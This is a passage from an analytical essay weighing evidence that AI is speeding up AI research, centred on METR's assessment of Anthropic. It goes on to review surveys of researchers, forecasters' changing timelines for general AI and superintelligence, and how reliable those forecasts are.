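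### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

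METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence it could publish relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis of the index | Speed relative to the earlier period |
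|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

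METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life" that this might change soon. The returns model assumes that AI does all the research, so it does not yet describe Anthropic. A doubling in the rate of progress is also compatible with any value of r, because it could be a one-time increase.

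Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The estimate of 80% therefore depends almost entirely on METR's judgement. There is some reason to trust it, since METR took no payment and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

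Anthropic had described the same trend more cautiously. In August it said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

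Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it by observing or expecting progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause of the speed-up. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones. Because the statement is partly a forecast by a company about to sell shares, it adds less evidence than METR's measurement.

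### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better software. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute still grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total.
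2. Better software requires both researchers' labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, and progress varies with the square root of their product, tripling it through labor alone takes nine times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary amount of labor keeps rising.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates the speed-up in labor at 4 to 9 times before the third step and about 10 times after it. A tenfold speed-up is like giving each researcher ten days of work time for every day that passes. This would achieve more than a team ten times as large could, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

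Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers implausible, although he had at first largely endorsed METR's conclusions. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}\,K^{0.45}$$

where L is research labor and K is the compute available for experiments. In this model, a researcher who becomes seven times slower does the same damage as a cut in K by a factor of 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. If AI really made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its best models. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

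OpenAI surveyed its researchers about both headcount and compute, and the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts the answers on both into a labor speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall rate of progress by only 10 to 12%. He suspects the true effect is somewhat larger. Because GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, the comparison is suitable for explaining an acceleration since late 2025, but OpenAI's researchers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's do.

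All these figures come from people's impressions, which misled the programmers in METR's 2025 trial. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could influence the answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called on Anthropic to publish the wording of its survey question and how long people had spent answering.

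METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

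Everyone in the pilot had AI, so reluctance to work without it could not distort the result as it did in METR's second productivity experiment. The pilot's weakness is that it tested only one task. A program can measure exactly how fast a script runs, and AI does best at work with such a clear target. If the same speed-up applied to all of a researcher's work, software progress would be 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4, times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. That would be a large gain from a change of model within one year, but it is much less than Cotra's reasoning requires.

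Tadepalli also argues that if AI's help with research were already decisive, Google DeepMind, with its weaker internal models, should have fallen further behind. Instead, its Gemini 4 models have nearly caught up with the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence, as he partly acknowledges, because the gap between unreleased models may still be large.

### Experiments and compute

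AI researchers need chips to test most of their ideas. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if experimental compute grew twice as fast as its trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli allows for this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

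AI may still deserve credit for the past year's progress if it made the extra experiments worth running. But that does not support premise (5), because a feedback loop that needs more and more chips can run only as fast as factories and budgets allow.

The effect on the returns model is large. If experimental compute is fixed and only labor grows with software quality, each doubling of quality raises research speed by a factor of 2^0.55 instead of 2. Each doubling then takes

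$$2^{1/r-0.55}$$

times as long as the last. With r = 1.25 this is 1.19, so progress slows down exactly as it did for r = 0.8 when compute was no obstacle. To accelerate, r would have to exceed about 1.8, which is well above Davidson and Houlden's middle value.

Defenders of premise (5) answer that better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If a given result takes half as much compute, the company can run twice as many. This is a good answer for small experiments. However, some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them near the scale of the best current models, and that scale keeps growing.

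In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to study whether labor could replace compute in AI research. Their basic analysis implied that it largely could. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, the analysis instead implied that extra labor was of little use without extra compute. They had too little data to decide between the two analyses.

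*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR saw data that Whitfill and Wu did not have, so its finding is some evidence that limits on experimental compute will not stop the acceleration immediately. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and the finding covers only one year, during which a company may still be able to increase its supply of chips.

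### Ideas that get harder to find

In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require sustained, accelerating growth, and that this is an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. One of his reasons is that research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. For example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

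The returns model already allows for discoveries getting harder to find. For any value of r, each doubling takes more effort than the last, and progress accelerates only if research speeds up by more than enough to compensate. In Bloom's example, research effort doubled roughly four times over about 43 years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That gives an r of about 5, so discoveries can get much harder to find without r falling below 1. Returns to AI research may differ from returns to chip research, but the example shows that Thorstad's premise does not establish his conclusion.

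Another of his arguments is harder to answer. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady improvements in performance. OpenAI's o3 showed the same pattern on ARC-AGI-1. Ten doublings of software quality let a company do about a thousand times as much with the same chips, but may improve ability by only a few steps.

A company could still use the savings to run a thousand times as many copies. If those copies worked together well, they might meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI agents as a separate path to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and self-improvement. Superintelligence might therefore arrive even if the feedback loop were weak.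 It is much less clear that more copies would ever produce the kind of mind Chalmers described, as far above people as people are above mice.

### From AI research to other fields

In his most important objection, Tadepalli grants that AI may soon automate AI research, but points out that METR's assessment is about progress towards that point and provides no evidence about what would follow. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts for 2027 he disputes, treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches the best experts at nearly everything as one more research milestone. Sceptics often reject this step because such an AI researcher may lack data from other fields and have no quick way to get them. In Chalmers's terms, they deny that other abilities rise along with the ability to build AI.

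Researchers get data much faster in some fields than in others. An AI researcher can often find out within hours or days whether a change to a training program has worked. But suppose a new drug takes two years to design and six years to test on patients. AI that designed the drug instantly would shorten the project from eight years to six, and AI a thousand times better than that would not shorten it further. A model learning to judge drug candidates would also have to wait for the trial results.

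The best reply is that a superhuman AI researcher could invent methods that need less data. Human doctors show that learning from less data is possible, since they become competent after seeing thousands of patients, not billions. Simulations can also replace some real trials, as they did when robots learned to walk. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that models already learn efficiently from their context.

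This reply shows that the step is possible, but not that it would be quick. AI has so far improved unevenly, and an AI that sped up its own development might for a time become more uneven, because its developers would get the fastest gains in work that a program can check. Superintelligence would still not arrive until AI had improved enough in the cognitive domain where its progress was slowest.

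### What a reasonable sceptic should concede

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sympathizes with the sceptics but thinks they should concede a good deal. He examines the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years and dramatically speed up progress. On this view, the speed-up will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

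Williams says responsible sceptics do not dismiss current models as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. He knows of no decisive argument against the view, so sceptics have to accept that it might be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

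He also concedes that the best objections concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. This concession fits most objections to premise (5). If r is 0.8 rather than 1.25, ten doublings take 12 years instead of three, but they still happen. The concession fits less well if returns are very low, since ten doublings would take about five centuries with an r of 0.5. A sceptic who accepts the direction of change can still reject premise (5), because it says that superintelligence would follow soon.

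Williams's general reason for doubting the view is that it predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history, and such a prediction needs unusually strong evidence. A measured doubling in one company's rate of progress is stronger evidence than sceptics had to answer a year ago. It would be stronger still if METR could publish the data behind its estimate of AI's share, or if another company's records showed the same thing.

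## What experts forecast and how their forecasts have fared

Most people cannot check METR's redacted evidence or work out the returns to AI research themselves, so they rely on those who follow the field closely. Premise (6) is that people who know the field well expect general AI soon, and that their judgement is good evidence. They do not all expect it soon. In large surveys, AI researchers have put general AI around the middle of the century, but by November 2026 several prominent forecasters expected it by 2030 or sooner.

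### Surveys of researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 on when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 170 respondents included people at a conference on general AI and some of the most cited authors in the field. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

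The research project AI Impacts has since run a larger survey four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The median respondent also thought it 10% likely that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% likely within 30 years. So the typical researcher neither accepted nor dismissed premise (5), that superintelligence would soon follow.

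AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even these researchers answered before nearly all the results of 2025 and 2026.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published another survey in 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that 76% of 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often quote this survey as evidence that general AI is far away, but the question was about a method, not a date. Someone could think that scaling is not enough and still expect researchers to find the missing idea next year.

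The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave its latest forecast in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote the year 2050 without the condition. Including the condition gives

$$P(\text{AGI by 2050})\approx0.8\times0.5=40\%$$

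The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These estimates are approximate because the calculation multiplies medians from separate questions. The panel's superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, also gave 80% but had a median year of 2047.

The panel's question depends on most panelists agreeing that AGI exists, so the answers combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics found an error in how it handled a question that asked panelists to predict one another's views.

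In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is weak evidence about when they expect general AI, since people can want a slowdown because of harms that AI already causes.

### Two similar questions with answers 69 years apart

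The HLMI question covers every task, and the question about full automation of labor covers every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, HLMI should bring full automation with it. For any year t, a consistent set of forecasts would therefore satisfy

$$P(\text{full automation by }t)\;\geq\;P(\text{HLMI by }t)$$

The 2023 forecasts break this rule badly. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. AI Impacts asked 1,714 people about HLMI and 774 about full automation, far too many for chance to explain the difference. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

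Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out two differences in how they asked. They told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. They asked about full automation after people had given dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about a job such as priest or kindergarten teacher may well lead someone to give a later date for full automation.

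A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. When people were asked to name the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, their answers came to 17 years from the survey. Others were asked for the probability of HLMI by certain years, and their answers implied that it would take 34 years to reach a 50% chance.

These results suggest that many researchers had no settled view on the date and formed one while answering. The survey therefore doesn't show that experts expect general AI in 2047, or in 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance of general AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range summarizes the researchers' beliefs more fairly than either single date.

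Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. But the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Some of this difference arises because most of the tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the launch of ChatGPT between the two surveys seems to have changed researchers' general outlook more than their detailed expectations.

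### Company leaders and independent forecasters

Forecasts by individuals are easy to misquote because many have changed several times. They also refer to different events.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI, able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. The forecast now looks too early, because little time is left and no public model has met Epoch AI's employee standard on a single task, though outsiders can't rule out that an unreleased model comes closer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious, saying, also in March 2025, that it would take five to ten years.

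The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its main milestone used to be the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The April 2025 scenario put this in 2027. In December, a new model described in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved it three to five years later. The estimates then moved earlier. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its leaders, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). A news story in October still gave his median as 2034, an estimate he had abandoned months before.

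The largest change came after METR's assessment of Anthropic. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. AI reaches this level when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

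They inferred from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their most aggressive forecast in August had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is the least trustworthy of these, because it comes from a model that had just made a large error and because METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3.

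Others gave new forecasts in the following weeks. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had argued for more than a year that AI's inability to learn on the job limited its usefulness, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he defended a much earlier date than that argument might suggest. Three days later he recorded a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed several of the changes and thought some people were overreacting.

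| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 10 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI able to do all white-collar work |
| Paul Christiano | November 16 | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 18 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than 50% likely |
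| Dwarkesh Patel | November 24 | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 27 | More than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years |
| Ege Erdil | November 27 | 10–20% chance of the same; median of 2040 for full automation |

### Early forecasts that were too optimistic

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him.

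Simon and Minsky forecast wrongly even though they knew as much about AI as anyone alive at the time. They had seen programs prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles, and they assumed that other abilities would follow at a similar pace, an assumption Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected and compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed. "About twenty years" is a convenient forecast because it is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it.

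If people were still following this habit, the wait they forecast would stay about the same from year to year. The table below compares the AI Impacts surveys with the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports the Metaculus median.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
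| HLMI, AI Impacts survey | 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| HLMI, AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| First general AI, Metaculus | January 2022 | 2055 | 33 years |
| First general AI, Metaculus | June 2025 | 2033 | 8 years |

The forecast wait for general AI on Metaculus shrank by 25 years in less than three and a half years, so recent forecasters are clearly responding to something other than the passage of time. They could still be overreacting, as Simon did, but the failed predictions of the 1960s are a weaker argument against them than they would be if the forecast date kept moving later.

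### Recent forecasts that were too cautious

Since 2024 forecasters have usually underestimated progress, most obviously in mathematics. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first report, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a very hard mathematical problem by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI's model and then Alpöge, working with Claude, settled two Millennium problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few to predict anything like this, and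 Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd also compared forecasts by several groups with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. In August 2025, Todd expected the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, to be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

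Forecasts of METR's time horizons went out of date even faster. When the panel's spring survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts had in effect extended the 2019 to 2025 trend, but horizons were already growing faster than that.

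Cotra made a similar error in January 2026. Her median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and in March she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR has since warned that it can't measure such long horizons reliably with its existing tasks, so it may be impossible to check her new guess.

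Scoring forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates this pattern. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain score by 2030 and it does so in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too slow, whereas a forecast that was too fast can't be identified until its deadline passes. So even if half of all such forecasts are too slow and half too fast, every one that can be scored early will be too slow.

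Forecasts whose deadlines have passed are a fairer sample, and their results are more mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites a survey in which forecasters expected the top score on a programming benchmark to be 88% at the end of 2025, but it was 81%. They also predicted that the leading AI companies' revenue would be only about half of what it was.

Forecasters have also done well on the wider economy. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The panel seems to give weight to the difference between what AI can do and the effect it has. Among experts who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale on which electricity is level 8. The panel defines general AI by its ability to do people's jobs, so underestimating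 AI's mathematics scores doesn't show that the panel's date for general AI is equally far off.

### How AI 2027 has scored

Unlike most scenarios, AI 2027 makes many numerical predictions, and its authors have graded them. For each prediction, they estimate how fast reality has moved relative to the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and in July they revised this to about 75% as more data arrived. Their August update gave a range of 70–90%.

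The average includes some predictions that were too fast and others that were too slow. The scenario predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of that year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Time horizons grew at either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the scenario's published graph or its underlying model, which didn't match because the graph contained an error.

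In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If everything since its publication in April 2025 runs at a fraction v of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario puts m months after publication happens after

$$\frac{m}{v}\ \text{months}$$

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
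| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

So the scenario, which many readers considered extreme when it came out, could be a third too fast and still put superintelligence in this decade. But the graded predictions cover only benchmarks, money and computing before the intelligence explosion, so they don't test the scenario's boldest claim, that a feedback loop then produces superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing and staff to slow, which moved their range for that year of rapid change to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

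### Expertise, selection and incentives

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, who are experts in AI research, may lack skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have that skill but underestimated AI progress the most. They usually assume that things will change slowly, which works well for most political questions but badly for an exponential trend.

People who forecast benchmark scores well may not be as good at forecasting when general AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think the scores reveal little about how close general AI is. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, which Erdil co-founded. Nobody has a track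 record of predicting the date of general AI, because under the stricter definitions it has not arrived.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff use models that the public hasn't seen, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But people who already believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to apply to work there. Surveying new recruits before they see any internal models would help to separate the effect of inside knowledge from that of self-selection.

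University researchers are a different group. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024, 77% of them at universities or research organizations. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, 5% named hype and 3% named existential risk. Most university researchers have no access to unreleased models, and some might find their own work less valuable if scaling were enough to produce general AI. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys may still overrepresent optimists, because people choose a field partly for its promise.

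Company leaders have a financial reason to name early dates, but that doesn't explain all the early forecasts. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, yet he wants the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets from theft, and a pause would cost OpenAI a great deal. Forecasters at safety organizations have a different incentive, since their work attracts more attention and funding when danger seems close. Incentives are a reason to examine someone's argument more carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

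### Forecasts based on the same evidence

When many people agree, it matters whether they reached their views separately. Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the errors in 2,778 researchers' forecasts have a correlation of 0.1, the forecasts are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, to about two. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and see the same charts, so their errors are probably quite strongly correlated. A larger survey therefore measures their opinion more precisely but adds little evidence about when general AI will arrive.

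The forecasts of November 2026 are an especially clear case of forecasters relying on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their change of mind, and Mowshowitz describes many other people revising their forecasts in response to it. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and thinks METR's findings are three times as likely if one is coming as if it isn't, should raise that chance to 43%. If they then hear that five forecasters have changed their minds, and count each change as separate evidence of equal strength, they will raise it to over 99%. But all five may only have read the same METR report, which is mostly an analysis of one company's data.

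Forecasts based on METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index or growth in compute add little evidence for someone who has already weighed those trends. They still have some value, because experts may know better which trends to trust. For someone with no time to examine the trends, the forecasts are a good reason not to dismiss the possibility of general AI within a few years.

Disagreement between people who have seen the same evidence can be more informative than agreement. Erdil knew of METR's findings and still put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at only 10–20%. He and Kokotajlo differ mainly on whether better software can keep speeding up AI research if the supply of chips is fixed. That depends on the returns to research, so counting experts on each side can't settle it.

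The next few years may not show which of them has the better judgement. Suppose someone trusts the two equally, and takes Kokotajlo's forecast of an explosion within three years as 50% and the other as 15%. If the explosion happens in that time, the chance that Kokotajlo's forecast is the better one rises to 77%. If it doesn't, that chance falls only to 37%, because he also thought it might well not happen.
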